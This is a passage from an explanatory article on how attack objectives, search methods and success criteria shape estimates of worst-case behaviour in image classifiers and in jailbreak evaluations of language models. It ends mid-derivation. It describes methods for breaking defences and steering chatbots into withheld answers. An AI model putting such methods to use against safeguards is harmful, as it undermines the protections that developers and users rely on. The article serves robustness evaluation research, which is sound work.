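# How the Choice of Attack Objective Shapes Estimates of a Model's Worst-Case Behaviour

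## What is an attack objective, and what worst case does it stand for?

An adversarial evaluation of a machine-learning model is a search for inputs that make the model fail. The practice developed around image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a class from a fixed list. In the early 2010s, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier name the wrong object. Evaluators now search in much the same way for prompts that lead large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to give answers that their developers trained them to withhold. People call such a prompt a jailbreak.

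Nobody can try every input, so the evaluator uses a number, called the attack objective, to rank candidates and decide which to keep. For a classifier, it is usually a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. For a chatbot, it might be the probability that the answer opens with "Sure, here is", the probability that the model refuses, or a harmfulness score from a judge, a second model or classifier that reads the answer. The evaluator actually wants to know how badly the model can behave on the worst input it might receive. The usual objectives are surrogates, which stand in for that true goal and are easier to optimise. Every robustness figure from such a search therefore depends on how well the surrogate matches the true goal.

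### The worst case as a quantity

Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the attacker may use. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so its behaviour on an input $x$ is a spread of possible answers $y$, each with its own probability $P(y \mid x)$. Let $h(y)$ be the harm of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst case is then

$$W = \max_{x \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,h(y)\,].$$

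The $\mathbb{E}$ averages the harm over all the answers the model might give to $x$, weighted by their probabilities, and the maximum picks the allowed input with the highest average. The attacker therefore chooses the prompt but not which answer the model samples. If $h$ is always 0 or 1, the average is the probability of a harmful answer, and $W$ is the highest such probability over all allowed inputs. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack on a language model in this form, with "reward" in place of harm because its method comes from reinforcement learning.

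A standard image classifier returns the same class every time it sees the same picture, so the average drops out. Take a picture $x_0$ whose true class is $c$, and let $N_\varepsilon(x_0)$ be all the pictures that differ from it by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ at any pixel. Then

$$W(x_0) = \max_{x \in N_\varepsilon(x_0)} \mathbf{1}[\,f(x) \neq c\,],$$

which is 1 if even one allowed picture fools the classifier $f$, and 0 if none does. The mean over a test set is the share of pictures that an ideal attacker could spoil, and what remains is the true robust accuracy. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, allow any loss function in place of the simple right-or-wrong count and call the mean the adversarial risk.

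Both maxima are hard to find. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the problem is NP-hard in most practical settings, which means that no known efficient method always solves it exactly. Language models add another difficulty, because someone has to decide how harmful a piece of free text is to assign $h(y)$, whereas checking a classifier's answer only requires comparing two labels. Schwinn and colleagues note that human raters disagree about harmfulness, that many answers fall between a refusal and real help, and that no standard measure of distance between texts captures their meaning.

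### The numbers that an attacker can read off a model

Classifiers and language models both end by computing a raw score, or logit, for each option and turning the scores into probabilities with a fixed formula called the softmax. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.0 for fox. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

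Two losses are common in this field. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a chosen answer, so for "cat" it is about 0.41. Margin loss is the highest logit among the incorrect classes minus the correct class's logit, which here is 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. If an attacker alters the pixels so that the logits become 1.0, 1.5 and 0.0, cross-entropy loss rises to about 1.10 and margin loss to +0.5. A positive margin loss means that the classifier is wrong, and here its top class is now "dog".

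At each step, a language model uses the softmax to give every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a longer passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If the three tokens of an opening have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the opening has a probability of 0.36. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the opening's cross-entropy is the sum of the three tokens' losses, about 1.02. An attacker who wants the model to produce the opening lowers this loss, whereas an attacker who wants a classifier to miss the right class raises that class's loss.

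A decoding rule turns the model's probabilities into an answer. The simplest rule takes the most probable token at every step, so it always produces the same text. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) calls this greedy decoding, and we call its output the greedy answer. The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random according to the probabilities. The choice of rule can determine whether a failure appears at all. Suppose the model puts 55% of its probability on a first token that leads to a refusal and 45% on one that leads to compliance. The greedy answer is then always a refusal, while nearly half of the sampled answers comply. $W$ averages over the answers that sampling can produce, including the greedy one.

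### The four parts of an attack evaluation

An evaluation has a threat model, an objective, a search and a success criterion, which papers do not always distinguish. The threat model specifies which inputs the attacker may use and what the attacker knows about the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goals in the threat model, but here they are part of the success criterion. The search is the procedure for finding inputs that score well on the objective. The success criterion is the rule for deciding afterwards whether the attack worked, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases that meet it.

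*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), an early study of chatbots, shows how the parts can differ within one experiment. The aim was to make models produce toxic language.

- **Threat model:** the attacker had full access to the model and could insert up to thirty tokens into the user's messages, but could not touch the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.
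- **Objective:** the probability that the answer would begin with a chosen toxic string.
- **Search:** two published optimisation methods, ARCA and GBDA, which look for suitable tokens.
- **Success criterion:** the chosen word appears anywhere in the output.

The objective covered only the start of the answer, although the criterion covered all of it, because optimising the criterion directly would take more computation. The attacker would have to generate the whole answer token by token and trace the effect of each change back through every step, whereas scoring a fixed opening takes a single pass through the network. The researchers also relied on the observed tendency of models to continue harmfully once they have begun that way. The criterion was imperfect too, because its word search still counted a success in the handful of cases where the model swore and then added that it was only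 joking.

Attack objectives for language models fall into two families, which *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares. The first maximises expected harmfulness over the allowed changes to the input, which is the quantity inside $W$, provided that harm can be measured. The second fixes a harmful target output and changes the input to make that output more likely. It needs no measure of harm during the search, but it relies on the chosen target being a good guide to what the model would do at its worst.

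The search method is another separate choice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) groups the options into gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary and other search methods, and attacks written by hand. Researchers can run any of the automated methods with different objectives, so they can change the objective alone and see how the estimate changes.

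### Why a success proves more than a failure

Write $H(x)$ for the expected harm on input $x$, the quantity inside the maximum. Whatever allowed input $\hat{x}$ the search returns,

$$H(\hat{x}) \le W,$$

since no member of a set can exceed the set's maximum. Now suppose that an evaluator attacks many requests, draws one answer from the model for each prompt found, and correctly counts the harmful ones. On average the resulting ASR equals the mean of $H(\hat{x})$ over the requests, so it is a lower bound on the mean worst case, apart from sampling noise. (Drawing many answers per prompt and counting a success if any one of them is harmful measures something else, and that rate can exceed the probability for a single answer.) For classifiers the same inequality means that a measured robust accuracy can be too high but never too low. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true risk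 and the risk that a given attacker finds the model's "obscurity" to that attacker.

One harmful answer proves that harmful answers exist within the threat model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of attacks a kind of "existence proof", which needs no statistics. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide calls robustness a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works, and a list of failed attacks falls far short of showing that. Random testing is not enough either. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

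When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is weak, and the ASR alone cannot show which. In the toxicity study, ARCA and GBDA succeeded in between 0% and 8% of cases on Vicuna, the one model that had safety training. The researchers then tested both attacks on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, using cases where a brute-force search had already found an input that produced a particular rare continuation. Every case therefore had a solution, but ARCA found one in only 11% of cases and GBDA in 3%, so their failure on Vicuna is almost no evidence that Vicuna is robust.

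The same thing had happened in image research. A defence that cleans up pictures before classification kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation, but Uesato and colleagues reduced this to 0% with a stronger attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found that the attacks originally used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed a test with deliberately planted weaknesses. The pattern continued with language models when Nasr and colleagues broke 12 recent defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

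A failed attack is evidence of robustness if the attacker knew the system, had ample computing power and adapted the attack to the defence, and the 2019 guide treats it as such. The weight of that evidence depends on how likely the same attack would have been to succeed against a vulnerable model. Evaluators can also seek a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed input can cause a failure or that failures stay below a stated bound. Certificates give an upper bound on $W$, while attacks give a lower bound. Schwinn and colleagues report that the two bounds are far apart for classifiers, and that the size of language models and the complexity of text widen the gap. Evaluators of large language models therefore have mostly the lower bound to work with.

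### When harmless answers count as harmful

The lower bound holds only if whatever the evaluator counts as a success is really a failure of the model. This condition is met almost automatically for classifiers, but often isn't for language models. According to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), earlier automated evaluations often counted an answer as a successful jailbreak merely because it was not an explicit refusal, and they substantially overstated how well attacks worked compared with human judgement.

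The problem persists. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models, trying each attack on 50 harmful requests per model. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data and translates the answer back. A keyword check, which looks only for stock phrases of refusal, counted 144 of this attack's 150 attempts as successes. An evaluator that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4. Nguyen and colleagues say that the gap alone does not show which check was wrong, but they also read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 translated the request back into English without answering it.

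Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for the simple case of one answer per request. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

With no false alarms, the second term vanishes and the ASR is at most $\alpha$, so the lower bound still holds if the judge's only errors are misses. With false alarms, even a perfectly safe model ($\alpha = 0$) gets an ASR equal to the false-alarm rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators with human labels, and on one of the two datasets the best evaluator flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. At that rate, a judge that caught every harmful answer would turn a true 2% into a reported 7.7%.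 Attacks can increase judges' errors by producing unusual text, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) judges' accuracy fell to near chance.

### Four prompts and four choices

For example, suppose the threat model allows exactly four prompts, and the judge labels each answer 1 for harmful or 0 for not harmful. The judge's mean score is then the share of answers it labels harmful.

| Prompt | Probability of the target opening | Probability of refusal | Mean judge score | True probability of harm |
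|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.60** | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.05 | **0.10** | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | **0.45** | 0.10 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.35 | **0.30** |

An attacker who maximises the probability of the opening picks A, where six in ten answers start compliantly but only 2% are harmful. Geisler and colleagues show a real example of this, in which an attack on the small open model Gemma 1.1 7B made the target opening more than 60% likely, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. An attacker who minimises refusal picks B, where the model nearly always says something but 5% of its answers are harmful. An attacker who maximises the judge's score picks C, where 10% are harmful.

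The true worst case is D, at 30%, and only an attacker using the true objective would choose it. D has the least likely opening and the highest refusal rate of the four prompts, so an attacker guided by either number would rank it last. But the model answers D 40% of the time, and three quarters of those answers are harmful. More computing power would not have helped, because each attacker had already tried all four prompts.

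An evaluator who uses the judge both to pick the prompt and to score the result will report 45%. This overstates the model's true worst case, so the figure is no longer a lower bound. The prompt behind it, C, causes real harm only 10% of the time, and a developer who responds to the report by blocking C leaves D in place.

An estimate of the worst case can go wrong in three ways. If the objective is wrong, even a perfect search ends at the wrong input, as it did with A, B and C. If the search is weak, it misses the worst input even with the right objective. For example, an attacker who ranks prompts by true harm but never finds D stops at C and finds 10%. If the success criterion is wrong, the answers are misclassified. Someone who runs B and counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success reports 90%, when the real figure is 5%. As long as the success criterion is sound, the first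 two errors can only make the model look safer than it is. A faulty criterion can make the figure too high or too low, and when the figure is too high, it can hide the search's failure to find the worst prompt.

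## How much did the choice of loss change results for image classifiers?

Image classifiers give the cleanest evidence on attack objectives, because success is easy to check and researchers have tested different losses with the same search on the same networks. Changing the loss moves robust accuracy by a percentage point or two on many networks, but on one it cut the figure from about 86% to below 1%. Many of the large shifts come from networks whose outputs give the search no usable direction. The first famous case was a defence called defensive distillation.

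### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation in 2016 as a way to make any standard network more resistant to attack. The developer trains a first network with its logits divided by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. This network then labels the training pictures with probabilities, such as 80% "seven" and 20% "one" for a handwritten digit. The developer trains a second network of the same design on those labels at the same temperature, then removes the division when the network is in use. Attack success fell from 95% to 0.5%, and higher temperatures seemed to protect better. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, attack success was 91% at $T=1$, 24% at $T=5$ and 0.5% at $T=100$.

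Defensive distillation's protection came from the size of the logits. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 must learn logits about 100 times larger to give sensible probabilities, and they stay large when the division is removed. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured an average total logit size of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

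Large logits matter because most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the objective fastest. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ for its probability and $y$ for the correct class. The gradient of cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla \text{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i .$$

Every term has a factor that shrinks to zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. Multiplying all of the classifier's logits by 100 doesn't change its decision on any picture, but it can remove the gradient. For the cat picture, with original logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the probability of "dog" drops from 0.24 to about $4\times10^{-44}$. This is below the normal range of the 32-bit numbers that networks usually compute with, so the computer typically stores the probabilities as 1, 0 and 0. The gradient is then exactly zero,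 and the search has no direction to follow. The gradient of margin loss here is $\nabla z_{\text{dog}} - \nabla z_{\text{cat}}$, which contains no probabilities, so it still points towards the error. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence hides useful gradients in this way, deliberately or not.

Carlini and Wagner first broke defensive distillation by adapting the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, which alters a few pixels at a time. They divided the logits by $T$ before taking gradients, changed the formula that ranks the pixels, and altered single pixels instead of pairs. The attack's success rate on the distilled MNIST network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with 4.7% of the pixels changed on average. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner admit that this comparison isn't entirely fair, since they had tuned the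 attack to distilled networks, but it leaves little reason to think distillation helped.

Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring how much a picture has changed. All three had a 100% success rate on every distilled network tested, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes). The new attacks changed the search as well as the objective, so the jump to 100% doesn't measure the effect of the objective alone. A smaller observation in the same paper comes closer to isolating that effect. L-BFGS, an older optimisation method, got stuck on distilled networks when it used cross-entropy, but no longer failed when it used the logit-based objective. Dividing the logits by $T$ also fixed the problem.

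The same division did not make the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, work on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. One version of the pixel attack also fails on these networks, even though it uses logits directly, because it treats every change in a logit as equally important. Raising the logit of a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 has no practical effect on the probabilities, but it can make this attack reject a useful pixel.

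### Seven objectives in one search

The longer paper also contains an early controlled comparison of objectives. Carlini and Wagner wanted the smallest change $\delta$ that makes a network assign a picture $x$ to a chosen wrong class $t$. They had the computer minimise

$$\lVert\delta\rVert + c\, f(x+\delta),$$

where the first term is the size of the change, $f$ is an objective that reaches zero or less when the network picks $t$, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. They tried seven versions of $f$ on an undefended network with the same optimiser. Two of them were

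$$f_2 = \max\!\big(0,\ \max_{i\neq t} p_i - p_t\big), \qquad f_6 = \max\!\big(0,\ \max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t\big).$$

Both $f_2$ and $f_6$ measure how far the target class lags behind the leading class, and both reach zero when the target catches up. The only difference is that $f_2$ uses the softmax outputs and $f_6$ uses the softmax inputs. The published results cover 1,000 MNIST cases, and Carlini and Wagner report that the seven objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10. For each image, they considered the easiest wrong class to reach, a random wrong class and the hardest one.

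| Objective | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy ($f_1$) | 100% (2.46) | 100% (4.35) | 100% (7.76) |
| Probability margin ($f_2$) | 80% | 44% | 18% |
| Target probability alone ($f_4$) | 86% | 55% | 24% |
| Logit margin ($f_6$) | 100% (1.94) | 100% (3.47) | 100% (6.03) |

The figures in brackets are the average size of the change needed. They are comparable only between objectives that always succeed. An evaluator who chose $f_2$ and tested the hardest classes would have concluded that the network resisted 82% of attacks, when it resisted none.

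Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the constant $c$. As a picture moves in a straight line towards an error, the target's logit rises fairly steadily, but its probability stays almost flat and then rises sharply. An objective like $f_4$, which depends directly on that probability, needs a huge $c$ (about a million on average for $f_4$) before the search moves at all. Once the picture has moved a little, the objective multiplied by the same $c$ far outweighs the size term, and the search moves quickly in a poor direction. They don't spell out the argument for $f_2$, but $f_2$ is made from the same probabilities and is flat in the same places.

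The paper calls cross-entropy the worst performer of the seven losses, which is odd because it always succeeded while three others often failed. It did need changes about a quarter larger than the logit margin needed. This experiment counted a change of any size as a success, so the difference did not affect the success rate. Most later work measures robust accuracy under a fixed limit on the size of the change. Some of the larger changes would exceed that limit, and the network would look safer.

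The experiment also shows that the objective and the search interact. Pixel values have to stay within a valid range, and Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of enforcing this. The objective $f_2$ succeeded on 44% of random target classes with one of them and 74% with another. The logit margin succeeded on 100% with all three.

### Three losses on 43 networks

By 2020 the most popular test of a defence was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step moves the image back inside the allowed set. Most evaluators ran it with cross-entropy as the loss. Croce and Hein (2020) argued in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that this default was one reason so many published defences later failed.

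They demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues that was trained without distillation. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which changes none of its decisions, and ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy each time. Without division, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely worked. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. In the full comparison, this network, which classifies 81.3% of unmodified test images correctly, had an accuracy under attack of 78.9% with cross-entropy and about 40% with margin loss. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43%, so they were not misled, though anyone who ran the standard test would have been.

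Croce and Hein then proposed a loss that rescaling can't affect. The three losses are

$$\text{CE} = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \text{Margin} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y, \qquad \text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. Adding the same number to every logit, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, never changes which class comes first. The cat picture shows how the losses respond.

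| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.41 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 1.00 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 200, 100, 0 | 0 after rounding | −100 | −0.5 |

All three losses stay the same when a constant is added to every logit, but only DLR also stays the same when the logits are rescaled. Margin loss is still much less fragile than cross-entropy in practice, because PGD under a per-pixel limit uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and for margin loss, rescaling doesn't change these signs unless the numbers become too extreme to store. Its advantage over cross-entropy in these tests is therefore unsurprising. DLR's denominator also favours images in which the top two classes are close and the third is far behind, which biases the search towards changing the decision.

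Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 networks trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. They used APGD, an improved version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. With APGD, mean robust accuracy was 54.00% under cross-entropy, 49.46% under margin loss and 48.53% under DLR. The most consistent version of ordinary PGD gave 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47% for the same three losses. Improving the search therefore lowered the mean by about one to two points, while replacing cross-entropy lowered it by about four to five and a half.

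Eight of the 43 networks account for practically the whole average gap between cross-entropy and DLR. Among the other 35, the differences run both ways and cancel out. One network by Pang and colleagues adds two points to the mean because it was 85.6% robust under cross-entropy and less than 1% robust under either of the other losses. A network by Wang and Zhang was 68% robust under cross-entropy, 64% under margin loss and 37% under DLR, so margin loss can also greatly overestimate robustness. On the well-known CIFAR-10 network by Madry and colleagues, cross-entropy was the strongest of the three losses, by 1 to 1.5 points. An evaluator who used one loss for every network would usually have been nearly right but occasionally wrong by tens of points, with no way to tell which from the result.

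However, the choice of loss made only a marginal difference when Croce and Hein repeated the comparison under the L2 norm, which limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares) instead of the change at each pixel. This may be due more to the networks than to the norm. Only six were tested, and their published robustness figures mostly held up well when Croce and Hein retested them, so the sample hardly included the kind of network on which the loss matters most.

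### Why several losses beat one

If no loss is best everywhere, an evaluator can run attacks with several losses and count an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Because each attack gives a lower bound on the model's worst-case error, the combined estimate is at least as close to the truth as the best single attack's. The only drawback is the extra computing time.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, works on this principle. It has four parts and no settings for the user to adjust:

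- APGD with cross-entropy;
- APGD with a version of DLR that aims at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs only the network's scores, not its gradients.

Targeting particular classes made a large difference. Suppose "dog" is the closest rival to "cat" on the original picture, but the allowed changes can raise the score for "fox" much further. An attack using margin loss or ordinary DLR starts by raising the score for "dog", because it is the closest rival, and may never find the change that would make the network answer "fox". On the colour-picture datasets, the version of DLR that tries each rival separately gave a lower robust accuracy than the ordinary version for 35 of 36 networks. For one network, it gave 35.9% instead of 48.4%.

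The gradient-free attack, a random search, addresses a failure that no choice of loss can fix. A network by Xiao and colleagues responds to its input in sudden jumps, which makes its gradients uninformative. Its accuracy was 40% under cross-entropy, 32% under the targeted DLR and 79% under FAB, the same as with no attack. Random search lowered it to 20%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.5%.

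Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest over 50 networks from 35 papers. Of the 49 that give the same answer every time, 48 were less robust than their papers had reported. Thirteen dropped by more than 10 points, and eight of those by more than 30. Of the nine networks with built-in randomness, seven dropped by more than 10 points. Several defences that had claimed the best results of their time were weaker than the network that Madry and colleagues had published in 2018. These drops reflect everything that differed between the old and new tests, including the search and the amount of computing. Within AutoAttack, the targeted DLR attack alone beat the published evaluation on 45 of the 49 networks, while the cross-entropy attack beat it on 21.

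An evaluator can also switch losses during a single run. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, divided 100 steps of plain PGD into two or three equal stages and changed the loss at the start of each. Combining cross-entropy with either of the logit-based losses beat every loss used alone on all 25 networks they tested. The total number of steps was the same, so extra computation cannot explain the gain. On CIFAR-10, switching from cross-entropy to DLR halfway through gave robust accuracies 1.39 points lower on average than using the better of the two losses for each network throughout. On four ImageNet networks (photographs in 1,000 classes), the average gain was 2.29 points.

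When attacks combine losses, which losses they combine matters more than how many. Margin loss followed by DLR gave almost exactly the same results as margin loss alone, which makes sense because the two have the same numerator. Cross-entropy is often the weakest of the three alone, but it depends on every class at once and so takes the search to different places. Antoniou and colleagues found that the image moved further when the loss switched, which fits the idea that the second loss frees a search that had stalled under the first. Adding a third loss helped little, and sometimes did slightly worse than two, since each stage then had fewer steps.

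### Where AutoAttack stands now

AutoAttack became the default, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public benchmark for robust image classifiers. Most leading entries on that benchmark use adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures, and for these networks AutoAttack's figures have been hard to improve on. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran 17 attacks together on the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks. The combination lowered AutoAttack's figure by 0.99 points for one network and by less than 0.2 for the other nine. An attack in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), derived from a different mathematical formulation, also gave the same estimates. These attacks differ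 enough that their agreement is some evidence that the estimates are accurate.

The choice of loss still matters on these networks. Xie and colleagues tested 29 of them, and PGD with cross-entropy gave robust accuracies 2 to 9 points higher than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack also uses far more steps, so the loss explains only part of this gap. Still, a few points matter on a leaderboard where 0.4 points separated the top two CIFAR-10 networks. Small departures from the standard procedure matter for the same reason. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used AutoAttack without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100, and its figures were about half a point above the official ones. The paper treats every network alike, so its internal comparisons are unharmed, but its figures can't be compared with the leaderboard's.

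The same 29 networks produced a twist on the result from 2016. Xie and colleagues maximised the probability margin, $\max_{i\neq y} p_i - p_y$, which is the untargeted relative of the $f_2$ that had done so badly. With the search held fixed, it beat cross-entropy, logit margin and DLR on all 29, by between 0.03 and 1.56 points. They show that its gradient is a weighted mixture of two directions, one that lowers the correct class and one that raises its leading rival:

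$$\nabla(p_{\max}-p_y) = p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla(\log p_{\max}),$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the rival's probability. Both parts vanish when $p_y$ is exactly 1, so this loss would be useless against a distilled network. Adversarially trained networks are presumably less extreme in their confidence, and the weighting can then do some good. The best loss thus depends on the kind of network under attack, and a ranking of losses from one generation of defences need not hold for the next.

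AutoAttack is much less reliable outside the family of networks that dominates the leaderboard, partly because of randomness in some networks' answers. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a system that picks a network at random from a group for each answer and that kept about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The paper attributes this to gradient masking and does not claim that the system is truly robust. AutoAttack has a special mode for randomised defences and displays a warning that recommends it, but the warning is easy to miss, and the mode contains only gradient attacks, which masking defeats.

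The defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, collects predictions from several layers of the network and merges them with an unusual voting rule. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, a group that includes both creators of AutoAttack, tested it more thoroughly in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). They measured 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, then improved the attack step by step.

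| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Search on a copy with a plain average as its voting rule | 32.6% |
| Gradients averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin-type loss | 11.3% |

The biggest single drop came from changing the objective but not the loss formula. The attackers computed the loss on a copy of the model without the voting rule, because that rule masked the gradients, and then tested the resulting pictures against the real defence. The last row combines three changes, so nobody can say how much the new loss contributed. It probably contributed little, since a parallel attack that used cross-entropy throughout reached 13.8%, which is within the margin of error. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best attacks lowered the figure from 47.9% to 13.6%. Zhang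 and colleagues conclude that running AutoAttack is not sufficient and that evaluators have to adapt their attacks to the defence. They also had to correct an earlier version of their own work, whose results were wrong because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the threat model permits.

The oldest problem in this history still occurs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers that read voting ballots and allowed the attacker to change every pixel by any amount. Robust accuracy should be zero, because the attacker can replace the whole picture, but one PGD-style attack with cross-entropy left a network with 16%. Testing with an unlimited attack takes little compute, and a result above zero shows that the attack is at fault.

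Some newer defences exploit the standard losses by adding dummy classes to the network. Classifying an image into a dummy class isn't a real mistake, but the standard losses treat it as one. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) points out that AutoAttack and similar tools try to make any other class overtake the correct one. The dummy class is the easiest to raise, so the attack pushes images towards it instead of finding changes that would cause real mistakes, and the defence appears much more robust than it is. Alternating between cross-entropy, margin loss and DLR would not solve this, because all three rise when a dummy class gains on the correct one.

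## When does maximising a substitute loss find the true worst case?

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if it finds the highest possible value. For example, an attack on a network with dummy classes can raise its loss as high as the threat model allows without causing a real mistake. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the published defences they studied, and they list the need for a consistent loss among the lessons of five.

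For a plain classifier, an attack either causes an error or doesn't, so consistency means that raising the objective never turns a success into a failure. Margin loss has this property because it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Leaving ties aside,

$$\max_{x \in N_\varepsilon(x_0)} \Big(\max_{i\neq y} z_i(x) - z_y(x)\Big) > 0$$

holds if and only if some allowed picture fools the classifier. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove this for any network and conclude that maximising the margin is equivalent to maximising the error itself. The probability margin and DLR are consistent too, since they are positive in exactly the same cases.

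Cross-entropy, by contrast, determines whether the classifier is right only when the loss is low or high enough. When the loss is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the classifier must be right. When it is above $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the correct class has less than $1/K$ of the probability, so another class must be more probable and the classifier is wrong. Between these values the classifier may be right or wrong. This range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and to 6.91 for a thousand. With two classes it disappears, and cross-entropy is consistent.

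Suppose a ten-class network assigns 11% probability to the correct class for one altered picture and at most 10% to any other class. It classifies the picture correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 2.21. For a second altered picture, it assigns 49% to the correct class and 51% to a rival, so it misclassifies the picture even though the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy keeps the first picture and discards the second.

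### A perfect search that fails

Robey and colleagues also construct a classifier small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs and three classes, with logits $(-x_2,\,-x_1,\,x_1)$. The starting point is $(0,-1)$, where the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and class 1 is correct. The attacker may add any shift $(a,b)$ whose Euclidean length is at most 0.8. The logits then become $1-b$, $-a$ and $a$, and the cross-entropy loss is

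$$\text{CE}(a,b) = \log\!\big(1 + (e^{a}+e^{-a})\,e^{\,b-1}\big).$$

The loss grows with $b$, so the best shift uses the whole budget and $b=\sqrt{0.64-a^2}$. What remains is to choose $a$ so as to maximise

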